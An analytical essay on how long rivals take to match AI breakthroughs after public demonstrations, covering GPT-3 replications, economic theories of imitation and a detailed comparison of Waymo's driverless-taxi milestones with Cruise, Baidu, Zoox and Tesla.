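# AI Breakthroughs That Rivals Took Years to Match After a Public Demonstration

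## What it means to match a public demonstration

Developers of artificial intelligence learn about many of one another's advances through *public demonstrations*, events that show rivals that a capability works. A company might publish a paper, open a product to customers, or send a car down an ordinary street with nobody at the wheel. The *leader* is the organisation that first shows a capability, and a *follower* is an organisation that later tries to reach it. The follower *matches* the leader when it reaches a stated level of that capability. In AI this has often taken only months, but rivals supposedly needed years to match a few achievements, even after seeing the results.

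In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, a language model (a program trained to predict text) that OpenAI had published that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and nobody had disclosed a larger model of its kind. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the meeting, reports an early suggestion that rivals catch up quickly: developers may have only six to nine months before others can reproduce their results. The summary gives no calculation behind the figure, and the meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, so it is best read as a hunch from people close to the work, though it is specific enough to check.

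The participants widely agreed that whoever was at the frontier should use the lag to set norms for those who would arrive later, though nine months is not long for that. Some recent proposals depend much more heavily on the lag. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States could slow its own AI companies for a while without falling behind China. The argument depends on two estimates, that the raw American lead is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if American work halted. If China needed only three months, the United States would lose its lead during a slowdown of most of a year, whereas if China needed four years, the slowdown could last far longer.

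### How much a demonstration gives away

What outsiders receive beyond the result itself is the leader's *disclosure*, and it comes in roughly four levels.

At the lowest level, a developer discloses only a result. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came close to this in 2024. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a progress report from a team trying to work out how the model functioned, reported that its implementation, training data and even complete outputs remained hidden. Outsiders may not get a fair look at the result either. Irene Solaiman points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that a developer can announce a system while keeping it fully closed, then choose flattering samples to show.

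One level up, the leader publishes its method, describing the system's design and training in enough detail for a competent team to build its own version. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. At the next level, the leader releases code and data, so the follower has much less code to write and data to collect. At the top level, the leader releases the trained model, which anyone can download and run.

Reaching one level does not always mean reaching the others. Meta's Llama models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta does not release the training code or datasets. Users therefore get the capability on the first day, but not everything they need to reproduce it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include everything an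 outsider needs for independent reproduction, including training data. Running a downloaded copy shows that a follower can use the leader's system, but not that the follower could have built it or could build the next one, so whether it counts as a match depends on which ability is being compared.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, estimates how much time each level of disclosure about GPT-3 was worth to groups trying to copy it. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, took its training settings from OpenAI's paper, which saved it about a month. The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more staff and money, by about two weeks. Missing datasets, and missing code to prepare them, delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks. These are best guesses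 with wide margins of error (the two months could be one or six), but the effects are small compared with the two obstacles Cottier ranks highest, the cost of computing power and the scarcity of people who knew how to train models of that size.

A bare demonstration mainly shows that something is possible, which can be valuable to know. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards*, an essay on how true information can do harm, uses the example of the atomic bomb, where merely demonstrating that the weapon works helps anyone thinking of building one. GPT-3 had a similar effect on the best-equipped laboratories. In Cottier's account, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but until GPT-3 they weren't convinced that such a model would be so useful or that enlarging it would bring such predictable gains. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first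 among the things that sped up similar models. He guesses that without the published papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the discovery, with a range of one to eighteen months. EleutherAI heard the same news but still needed the chips to build such a model.

A demonstration can reveal more when it is a working product. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes numerous claims, made within weeks, to have replicated o1's abilities, and shows that one simple route was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It also warns that a model trained this way cannot easily surpass the stronger one, and that many institutions may have obscured how they got their results. Distillation is possible only if the leader's product gives output that a rival can train on.

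### Three ways to state a lag

People who say that one developer is "a year behind" another may mean any of three things. To show the differences, we can use a hypothetical example in which two firms build robots that fold laundry, and performance is measured in garments folded per hour.

| Garments per hour | Leader gets there | Follower gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | January 2022 | January 2024 |
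| 20 | January 2024 | January 2025 |
| 30 | January 2025 | not yet |

The *milestone lag* is the time between the leader reaching a milestone and the follower reaching it. For folding ten garments an hour, the feat that first made the news, it is 24 months. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In January 2025, the follower folds 20 garments an hour, which the leader first did in January 2024, so the calendar lag is 12 months.

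The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level, 30 garments, if the leader stopped advancing today. The table is not enough to calculate it. The follower's last improvement of ten garments took a year, but some of that improvement came from *diffusion*, progress made by drawing on the leader's publications, products, outputs or former staff. As the follower approaches the level of a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy. If the next ten garments would take the follower 18 months, three newspapers could correctly report lags of two years, one year and 18 months on the same day.

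The milestone lag is the most reliable of the three measures, since it needs only two dated events and an agreed milestone. But it is often out of date, because the leader has usually moved on by the time a rival reaches the milestone. Catch-up time is closest to what a government considering a pause would want to know, but it is always an estimate because leaders keep advancing.

The economist Li Gan also distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. In an example in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach a halted leader. Gan takes both numbers as inputs from the judgement of the AI Futures Project. In the model, they are consistent only if about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion at first. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measures a backward-looking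 and a forward-looking gap, and for the Chinese developer Moonshot gets about five months by one and nearly nine by the other. The backward-looking gap is a calendar lag. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of a milestone lag rather than a catch-up time, because it runs from the leader's release date to the date on which a trend line puts the follower at the same level, while the leader keeps advancing.

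### What counts as a match

The choice of criterion can change the answer more than the choice of measure. GPT-3 best illustrates this because Rethink Priorities tracked its imitators for more than two years.

| Criterion for matching GPT-3 | First to meet it | Months from May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A follower has trained a better model | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | 7 |
| A follower that set out to copy GPT-3 comes within 2% of its scores | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 |
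| A university, independent group or very small company builds a comparable model on its own | nobody in the first two years | more than 24 |
| Anyone can immediately download a clearly better model | nobody by mid-November 2022 | more than 29 |

The last two rows are Cottier's judgements, held with 85 and 90 per cent confidence. The guess of six to nine months was right by the first row but more than a year too short by the second, and "reproduce their results" could mean either.

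Even the second row depends on a convention. Meta's OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just within a threshold that Cottier calls somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would not have counted as a match.

Delayed publication distorts the lag in the first row. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but published the paper a year later, so an outsider would have recorded a lag of 19 months behind GPT-3 instead of 7. Leaders hold results back too. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months sooner. The lag between two public events can therefore be longer or shorter than the lag between the two achievements, and rivals that keep their results secret look slower than they are.

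Matching can be defined by scale as well as quality. Under *first success*, a follower needs only a single working instance, such as one driverless car that completes one trip on a public road. Under *equal scale*, it needs as many cars over as large an area as the leader serves, which can take years longer. The equal-scale criterion also needs a date, because the leader's fleet keeps growing. The fleet on the day of the demonstration is a fixed target, but a follower measured against the current fleet may improve every year and never match it.

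*Equal cost* can favor either the leader or the follower. A taxi service that loses money on every ride, or a chip that does the leader's work at three times the price, matches the technical feat but not the economics. But followers can also spend less because they buy better equipment. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because Meta had a newer generation of chips.

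### Cases with no match yet

Sometimes no rival has yet matched a breakthrough. The lag in such an *unmatched case* is longer than the time elapsed so far, by an unknown amount. Leaving these cases out of the average makes imitation look faster than it is. Suppose rivals matched one breakthrough after six months and another after ten, and nobody has matched a third in five years. The two finished cases average eight months, but that figure leaves out the only evidence that imitation might be slow. Counting the third case as exactly five years would give a better average, though still too low.

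A missing match also needs an explanation, because a table of dates does not show whether a rival failed or never tried. EleutherAI tried to match GPT-3. By its own account in *EleutherAI* (2022), the group began in July 2020 with the goal of a publicly available replication, and the largest model it had released by the time of that paper had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's. This is evidence that GPT-3 was hard to match, at least for a group without much money. *O1 Replication Journey* states that equalling o1's performance was not its goal, so the gap between its results and o1's is weak evidence of how hard o1 was to match. Before GPT-3, Google had the means to build such a model but did not strongly believe it was worth building.

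Completed matches can also include idle time. Meta's project to copy GPT-3 took an estimated 78 days of a 23-month lag. Most of that lag had little to do with how long the work takes once a capable company decides to do it. Some of it was spent waiting for cheaper hardware and better public tools, and for some of it Meta had not started. So for any slow case, it matters when a rival began trying in earnest and how much it spent, as well as when it finished.

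The best-known AI breakthroughs that rivals supposedly took years to match all come from Alphabet companies. Waymo carries passengers on public roads in cars with no human aboard who can take over the driving. Google's Tensor Processing Units are accelerators, chips built to run the arithmetic of neural networks faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor can. AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous system for science, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks.

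## Theories of why a visible success can be hard to copy

Sociologists and economists were asking why some successes are hard to copy long before Waymo or AlphaFold existed. Their examples are lasers, airlines and photocopiers, and the economists mostly wanted to know why some firms stay more profitable than others, which is not quite the same question as why a rival takes four years to catch up instead of one. Still, each theory identifies a bottleneck, and these bottlenecks have different implications for how long catching up should take and what could shorten it.

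### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In January 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, whereas earlier designs had needed a partial vacuum. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the British laboratories that were trying to copy the laser, and later the North American ones they had learned from. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

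The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins traced, four involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who knew all the details but had never built the device, and both failed.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people haven't written down and pass on mainly by working together. Laboratories trying to copy a working laser had trouble partly because of ordinary secrecy, since competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Complete openness would not have been enough, because the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory with a working laser shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the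 impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American team built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Other details that looked trivial were crucial. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (opposition to changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding up the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built the same frame at home.

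If tacit knowledge is the bottleneck, the lag should depend on access to people much more than on publication, and it should shrink quickly once an experienced person arrives. It need not be long. Eighteen months after the announcement, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it. (The Canadians had first run it in early 1968 and kept it classified for two years, so a lag counted from the achievement would be longer.)

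The main objection is that a capable team can work out for itself what it cannot learn from others. Collins accepts that this is possible, and notes that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser. He also says that the case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that nobody had learned the craft as a student. Tacit knowledge can also be written down. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American group that used it began by telephoning its authors.

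### Success that nobody can explain

Economists have studied a problem similar to the laser builders' ignorance of their own machine. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) modelled what happens when nobody can be sure which actions produced a good result, a condition they call *causal ambiguity*. According to Reed and DeFillippi's *Causal ambiguity*, Lippman and Rumelt meant insiders as well as outsiders, but their model did not identify the sources of the ambiguity.

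In the model, many firms can pay a fixed cost to enter an industry. Only after paying does a firm learn its efficiency, which is drawn at random from a known distribution. According to a summary by the strategy scholar Peter Zemsky, quoted in Klein's *Why Do Firms Differ?* (2012), firms with bad draws leave and the survivors earn unusually high profits on average, even though a firm deciding whether to enter can expect only to break even.

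Rivals may choose not to copy a success because the attempt is a poor bet, even if copying is possible. Suppose that an attempt to copy a product costs $10 million, and that one attempt in five works and brings in $50 million. On average, an attempt only breaks even. An outsider who sees a firm $40 million ahead and nobody rushing to copy it may wrongly conclude that copying is impossible.

In this theory, the lag depends partly on luck and heavily on how many rivals try. If each attempt has a one in five chance of success, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Rivals should therefore soon match a product that many rich companies want, while one that interests only two or three might go unmatched for years even if it isn't especially difficult to copy.

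Lippman and Rumelt's model treats the uncertainty as irreducible, which is questionable because real followers run experiments. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage*, a theoretical paper by Michael Ryall, finds that ambiguity is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting advantage of this sort. Ambiguity makes it harder to learn by watching, but a follower can still learn by trying unless the capability is also complex. Ambiguity can also hurt the leader, since a firm that doesn't know why it succeeded will have trouble doing it again. In *Competencies and firm performance*, a study of 224 executives in 17 organisations, King and Zeithaml (2001) call this tension the causal ambiguity paradox.

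### Many choices that have to fit together

Southwest Airlines kept its fares low with practices that any passenger could see. It served no meals, assigned no seats, transferred no baggage to other airlines and flew only one type of aircraft, so crews could get a plane ready for its next flight in 15 minutes at the gate. Continental Airlines tried to imitate it with a service called Continental Lite while still running a full-service airline on other routes. *What is Strategy* (Porter, 1996) reports that baggage transfers delayed the planes, late and cancelled flights led to a thousand complaints a day, and the airline lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

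Porter argues that Southwest's choices reinforced one another, so copying only some of them gained a rival little and could even leave it worse off. He calculates that a rival with a 90 per cent chance of matching any one activity has an 81 per cent chance of matching two and a 66 per cent chance of matching four. In general, if a success rests on *N* choices and a follower copies each correctly with independent probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is *p*^*N*.

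Even a very good copyist will probably fail when *N* is large. With *p* at 0.95, the chance of success is about 36 per cent for 20 choices and about 8 per cent for 50. But these are the odds for a single attempt, and followers usually get more than one, so their success depends on what they can learn from a failure.

One kind of follower learns only whether the whole system works, and starts from scratch after each failure. Another can test each choice separately, keep the right ones and redo the rest. The table gives the average number of rounds each would need if every choice, new or redone, has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

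| Number of choices | Chance that all are right first time | Average rounds, testing only the whole | Average rounds, testing each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 8% | 13.0 | 2.0 |

If a round takes six months, the follower with 50 choices needs six and a half years if it can test only the whole, but about one year if it can test the parts. When a follower can check each choice separately, the number of choices has little effect on how long it takes.

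Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a more extreme example. A thief blindly trying combinations on a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief would need only about 500.

Mistakes may not be independent, which can make copying either harder or easier than the calculation suggests. A team that doesn't know about the laser's wire will make the same mistake in every round, so thirteen rounds will help it no more than one. But good teams tend to get most things right. If half of all followers copy each choice with 99 per cent reliability and the other half with 91 per cent, the average reliability is still 95 per cent, but the average chance of getting all 50 choices right at the first attempt rises from 8 to 31 per cent. Each team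 in the better half has a 60 per cent chance, and only one team has to succeed to end the leader's monopoly.

Whether a follower can test parts separately depends on how strongly they affect one another, which *p*^*N* ignores. *Imitation of complex strategies* (2000), by Jan Rivkin, models strategies that vary in the number of elements and the interactions among them. When the interactions are dense, the best choice for each element depends on all the others. A firm that improves one choice at a time soon reaches a mediocre combination that no single change can improve. If a firm instead tries to copy the leader's entire strategy, small errors greatly reduce its performance. Rivkin argues that this helps explain why some winning strategies remain unmatched even though anyone can inspect them.

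Even a few interactions between the parts of a design may be enough to make it hard to copy. In *The Dual Role of Modularity*, Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy ran computer simulations of leaders and imitators with three kinds of design. Imitation eroded the leader's advantage when the design was modular, meaning that its parts were independent. The advantage persisted when the design was only nearly modular or when every part depended on every other. However, Pil and Cohen argue that the simplicity that helps imitators copy a modular design also lets the leader search for improvements faster. A follower could then reach each milestone soon after the leader and still never catch up.

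This reasoning assumes that a follower has to reproduce the leader's combination. Often the follower only has to perform as well, and another combination may do that. Porter himself advises firms to look for a new position instead of becoming the second or third imitator of an old one. The calculation therefore works best as an estimate of how hard it is to copy the leader exactly, and it probably overstates how hard it is to match the leader's performance.

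### Assets that money builds slowly

A rival may know exactly how to copy a success and still need a long time to do it. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) illustrates this with a joke in which an American asks a British lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The steps are easy to follow, but the lord says they must be kept up for five centuries: good soil, good seed, daily watering and weekly mowing.

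Dierickx and Cool compare a firm's know-how or reputation to the water in a bathtub. A firm can open the tap as far as it likes, for example by spending more on research, but the level takes time to rise. Spending on research at a given rate over some period also adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half as long, an effect they call a *time compression diseconomy*.

Suppose that the know-how a firm gains in a year grows with the square root of its spending. A leader that spends $1 billion a year for four years spends $4 billion in total. A follower that wants the same know-how in two years must gain it twice as fast, which takes four times the annual spending, or $8 billion in total. Gaining it in one year would cost $16 billion. Under this assumption, halving the time doubles the total cost, so the lag depends on how urgently the follower wants to catch up and when it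 starts.

Other features of these assets affect the lag. A firm with a large stock of know-how often finds it easier to add more. One asset may also help build another, as when customers of a service network suggest improvements that a firm without such a network never hears about. Know-how also goes out of date, which helps followers unless the leader can renew it more cheaply than they can.

Many assets can be built quickly, as Dierickx and Cool say in a footnote, and haste can even save money. Among 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010, finishing a month sooner would have cut costs by an estimated $6.3 million on average. Followers can also find a substitute for an asset that is slow to build. Xerox's extensive photocopier service network would have taken a rival years to build, but Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, which removed much of the network's value.

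### What the follower already has

The theories so far are mostly about the breakthrough itself. Two others are about the rival trying to copy it, and they help explain why one rival can quickly match a demonstration while another does not.

David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* argues that inventors often lose the profits from an invention to others because they lack *complementary assets*, the other things needed to use it, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service. The British firm EMI developed the medical CT scanner, which hospitals could not use without training and maintenance. EMI had little of either to offer in the United States, while competitors such as General Electric had both. Within about eight years of introducing the scanner there, EMI had left the business.

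Complementary assets can therefore work for or against the leader. If followers already own them, the lag should be short and the leader may end up behind. If the leader owns them and they are specialised, so that they have little other use, followers need time to build their own. Generic assets make little difference, since anyone can buy or rent them. But Teece was explaining who profits from an innovation, and his theory is much less useful for explaining who can get it to work. It applies to matching a leader's scale or costs, and hardly at all to a first success in a laboratory.

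Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) concerns a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, absorb it and use it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so doing research helps a firm understand other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer notices which developments matter. Hiring a few experts may not fix this, because they need colleagues who can use what they know.

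If absorptive capacity matters, rivals already working on a problem should match a demonstration much sooner than the rest. The aftermath of GPT-3 fits this pattern, with DeepMind far quicker than EleutherAI, but EleutherAI also lacked chips. Absorptive capacity is generally hard to separate from wealth, and inferring it from how fast a firm copied something makes the explanation circular.

### Expectations for software, chips and vehicle fleets

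The theories suggest which kinds of product should be slower to match, but none of them predicts the lag in months. Surveys of firms in other industries have tried to measure that lag.

| Bottleneck | Software | Chips | Vehicle fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (Collins) | Short lag once experienced staff change employers | Longer, because designers and factories each hold part of the know-how | Long, because few people have ever run a driverless fleet |
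| Uncertain causes (Lippman and Rumelt) | Many rivals can afford to try, so one soon succeeds | Fewer attempts, each expensive | Very few attempts |
| Linked choices (Porter, Rivkin) | Short lag where developers can test parts alone | Simulation catches many errors, but some appear only in the finished chip | Long lag, because safety depends on the car, software and operations together |
| Slow-building assets (Dierickx and Cool) | Little delay, except for data that accumulates slowly | Some delay, as each generation builds on the last | Long delay for road experience and public trust |
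| Complementary assets (Teece) | Rivals can rent computers | Rivals can hire a factory, but must build software tools and win customers | Rivals need cars, depots and permits, city by city |
| Capacity to absorb (Cohen and Levinthal) | Common among AI developers | Concentrated in firms that already design chips | Rare, because carmakers and AI developers each know half the job |

Every row implies a long lag for vehicle fleets, so a slow match there would not by itself show which theory is right. The order of events would be better evidence. If complementary assets are the bottleneck, rivals should manage a first driverless trip fairly soon and then take years to assemble a comparable fleet. If linked choices are the bottleneck, the first trip should come late, and expansion might follow quickly once the whole system works.

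When engineers leave a leading chip company for a rival, the change in its lag helps show what the rival was missing. The lag should shrink much more if the rival lacked tacit knowledge than if it lacked a customer base or software tools that take years to build.

Large AI models only partly resemble ordinary software. Developers can test much of the code in minutes, but some mistakes appear only when the whole system is tested in a long, expensive training run. How quickly rivals match such a model should depend on how well small, cheap runs predict the results of the full one.

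## Driverless taxis: when rivals reached Waymo's milestones

Waymo took five years to go from one driverless trip to a public taxi service, and its rivals were much further behind on some steps than on others. The dates are fairly easy to establish, but companies have called cars "driverless" even with an employee aboard, and counting those cars changes some of the lags by months or years.

### Waymo's own dates

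On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in a small Google prototype called Firefly. Waymo (2023) says this was the first such ride anywhere without a human driver. The car had no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Mahan had ridden with the project before, in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and in 2014 in a closed parking lot (Waymo, *On the road with self-driving car user number one*, 2016).

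The public heard about the Austin ride more than a year later. KERA News (2016) reported it on 13 December 2016, the day Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced Waymo as a new venture. Measuring rivals' lag from that public disclosure instead of from the ride makes it 14 months shorter. The ride was also a single trip, from a park to a doctor's office, so it gave rivals little evidence of whether the car could do the same thing every day.

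In November 2017 Waymo (2017) announced that its minivans were driving near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads* dates the start of these tests to mid-October. Mahoney (2017) pointed out in *Waymo begins autonomous testing without 'safety driver'* that an employee still rode in each car, though not in the front.

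Waymo gave its first driverless rides to customers in 2019, to a limited group. On 8 October 2020 it opened the driverless service in Phoenix to the general public, at first with a long waiting list (Waymo, 2020). The 2020 date is the most useful for comparing taxi companies, because from then on outsiders could book a ride and see the service for themselves.

### When rivals opened a driverless service

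| Follower | Driverless rides for the public | Months after October 2020 | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | February 2022 | 16 | Free at first; paid rides from June 2022 (20 months) |
| Baidu Apollo Go | August 2022 | 22 | Date of the permits for paid rides |
| Pony.ai | March 2023 | 29 | Date of a permit for one district of Beijing |
| Zoox | September 2025 | 59 | Free rides in Las Vegas |
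| WeRide | November 2025 or earlier | at most 61 | Date of its driverless launch in Abu Dhabi |
| Tesla | January 2026 | 63 | 56 months if monitors in the car are allowed |

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, was the first large rival to match Waymo's driverless public service, in San Francisco. Baidu, the Chinese search company, followed six months later with permits to charge for rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing with no staff in the car. A smaller Chinese company, AutoX, had announced a driverless service for the public in Shenzhen in January 2021, but it never became a large operator. Rivals took three months to match Waymo if a small pilot counts, or about a year and a half if the company had to go on to run a substantial service.

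Zoox (owned by Amazon) and Tesla took around five years to match Waymo, though Tesla's date depends most on how "driverless" is defined. Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor the drive. In late November, Axios (2025) reported that Tesla's cars in Austin and San Francisco still carried human safety monitors. Tesla began removing the monitors in Austin in January 2026, a few cars at a time. By mid-May, 39 cars had no monitor, 27 of them in Austin and the rest in Dallas and Houston, according to a crowd-sourced count in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026).

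Waymo had an employee in the car during its 2017 tests near Phoenix, so it would be inconsistent to count those tests but dismiss Tesla's launch because of its monitors. If both count, Tesla's June 2025 launch came 92 months after Waymo's tests. This comparison is a little hard on Tesla, because it was carrying paying customers at its launch and Waymo in 2017 was not.

A rival can also match a milestone and later drop out. California regulators approved full taxi services for both Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco in August 2023. Cruise stopped operating late that year after a safety incident in October, and Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* attributes all of the state's growth since then to Waymo. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. In 2023 Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, appeared to be 16 months behind, but by the start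 of 2025 no American rival of any size was operating.

The table is biased because it lists only companies that succeeded. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. Neither program ever opened a driverless service to the public, and neither will, so any average of the six lags above leaves them out.

Cruise began driverless tests in San Francisco in December 2020, 38 months after Waymo began its own near Phoenix. It then took 14 months to open to the public, while Waymo had taken three years. This faster progress after a later start is consistent with linked choices being the bottleneck, but Cruise's sudden end makes it a doubtful example of success.

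### Counting rides

Baidu opened its service 22 months after Waymo but reported 250,000 weekly rides only six months after Waymo reached that number. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Baidu reported its 250,000 in October 2025. These are the companies' own figures, and Waymo counts only paid rides, while Baidu's count may include unpaid ones. Even so, a discrepancy of a few tens of thousands of rides would change the six-month gap by only a month or two, because Waymo was growing so fast (it had reported 200,000 weekly rides in February 2025).

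People quote a lag of about six months for language models. With driverless taxis, rivals needed many years only if we leave out China or judge by something other than rides.

The gap may have widened since. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid Waymo rides a week in June 2026. *Is Tesla losing the robotaxi race today?*, from the market blog New Market Pitch, puts Baidu's best week above 350,000 rides. These figures are a poor basis for calculating a lag because the blog is a weak source and a best week is not an average.

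### Counting Tesla's miles

Tesla does not publish a count of driverless rides comparable with Waymo's, but both companies report miles. In its best week up to mid-October 2026, Tesla's cars covered 558,000 miles with no monitor aboard. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives this figure, which comes from Tesla's own reports by way of Robotaxi Tracker, a community project. Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, about seven times as many. To work out how far behind Tesla is in time, we need to know when Waymo was driving 558,000 miles a week.

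Waymo publishes running totals of its rider-only miles, so dividing the difference between two totals by the weeks between them gives a weekly average. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, counted 7.14 million miles through October 2023. Waymo (2024) reported 22.2 million through June 2024 in safety data released that September. An insurance study that NBC Bay Area reported on used 25.3 million through July.

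| Period | Waymo's rider-only miles | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to June 2024 | 15.1 million | 434,000 |
| July 2024 | 3.1 million | 700,000 |
| January to March 2025 | 21 million | 1.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 3.90 million |

Waymo thus averaged less than Tesla's figure of 558,000 miles a week over the eight months to June 2024, but more in July. The third quarter of 2024 is the first in which Waymo's average was clearly above that figure, though it may have been above it in the second quarter too. The public totals do not separate the second quarter from the months before it, because the first batch of data on Waymo's safety site ended in June 2024, according to the site's release notes (Waymo, 2025). If mileage grew at a constant percentage rate from November to July, Waymo averaged roughly 570,000 miles a week in the second quarter, but the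 gap between that and Tesla's figure is much smaller than the error of the estimate.

The lag is 26 to 29 months, depending on which quarter is used, measured from the middle of the quarter to mid-October 2026. The comparison slightly favours Tesla because it compares Tesla's best week with an average for Waymo.

### Elon Musk's claim of victory

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, drew a different conclusion from the same source. In late October a chart circulated showing that Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in the week ending 18 October, compared with Waymo's 406,000. Musk replied that it "was never a real contest".

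As Lambert explained, the Waymo figure was an average for April to June. Waymo publishes its data about three months after a quarter ends, so the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with older Waymo data. Tesla's lead was 8 per cent, and Waymo would have erased it by growing that much in Austin over the intervening months. Nobody outside Waymo could have known in October which company was ahead in Austin. Waymo was far ahead nationally, driving more miles a week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area than Tesla did in its whole network.

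Musk may have been right about Austin a few weeks later, because Tesla's mileage was growing very fast. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). It announced one million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), had reached about 3.1 million by 18 October, and announced ten million on 2 December.

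Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether that last number includes miles with a monitor aboard. Tesla's daily mileage suggests that it includes few or none. According to 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, a post on the Chinese portal Sina, Tesla's mileage counter now rises by 370,793 kilometres a day, up from 129,713 a month and a half earlier. The earlier rate is 564,000 miles a week, almost exactly the driverless figure for mid-October. If the daily rate then rose steadily to the new one, the fleet would have added about seven million miles by 2 December, bringing the total from 3.1 million to about ten million.

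Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that Waymo had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. The total reached 71.1 million by the end of March 2025, so Waymo averaged about 1.6 million miles a week in that quarter. Tesla's calendar lag in early December was therefore about 22 months. Tesla had advanced as far in six or seven weeks as Waymo had in six to nine months.

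| Criterion | Waymo | Tesla | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driverless trip on public roads | October 2015 | June 2025 | 116 |
| Driverless rides for the public | October 2020 | January 2026 | 63 |
| Ten million driverless miles in total | around January 2024 | December 2026 | about 35 |
| 558,000 driverless miles a week | second or third quarter of 2024 | October 2026 | 26 to 29 |
| 1.6 million driverless miles a week | first quarter of 2025 | December 2026 | about 22 |

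Tesla's trip in the first row was a new car driving itself from the company's Austin factory to its buyer, with nobody aboard. The gap between the two companies is nearly ten years in the first row and less than two in the last. The early rows show how long Tesla took to get started, while the last comes closest to describing where it stands now. Tesla could still take longer than 22 months to catch up, since it may not sustain the growth of one autumn.

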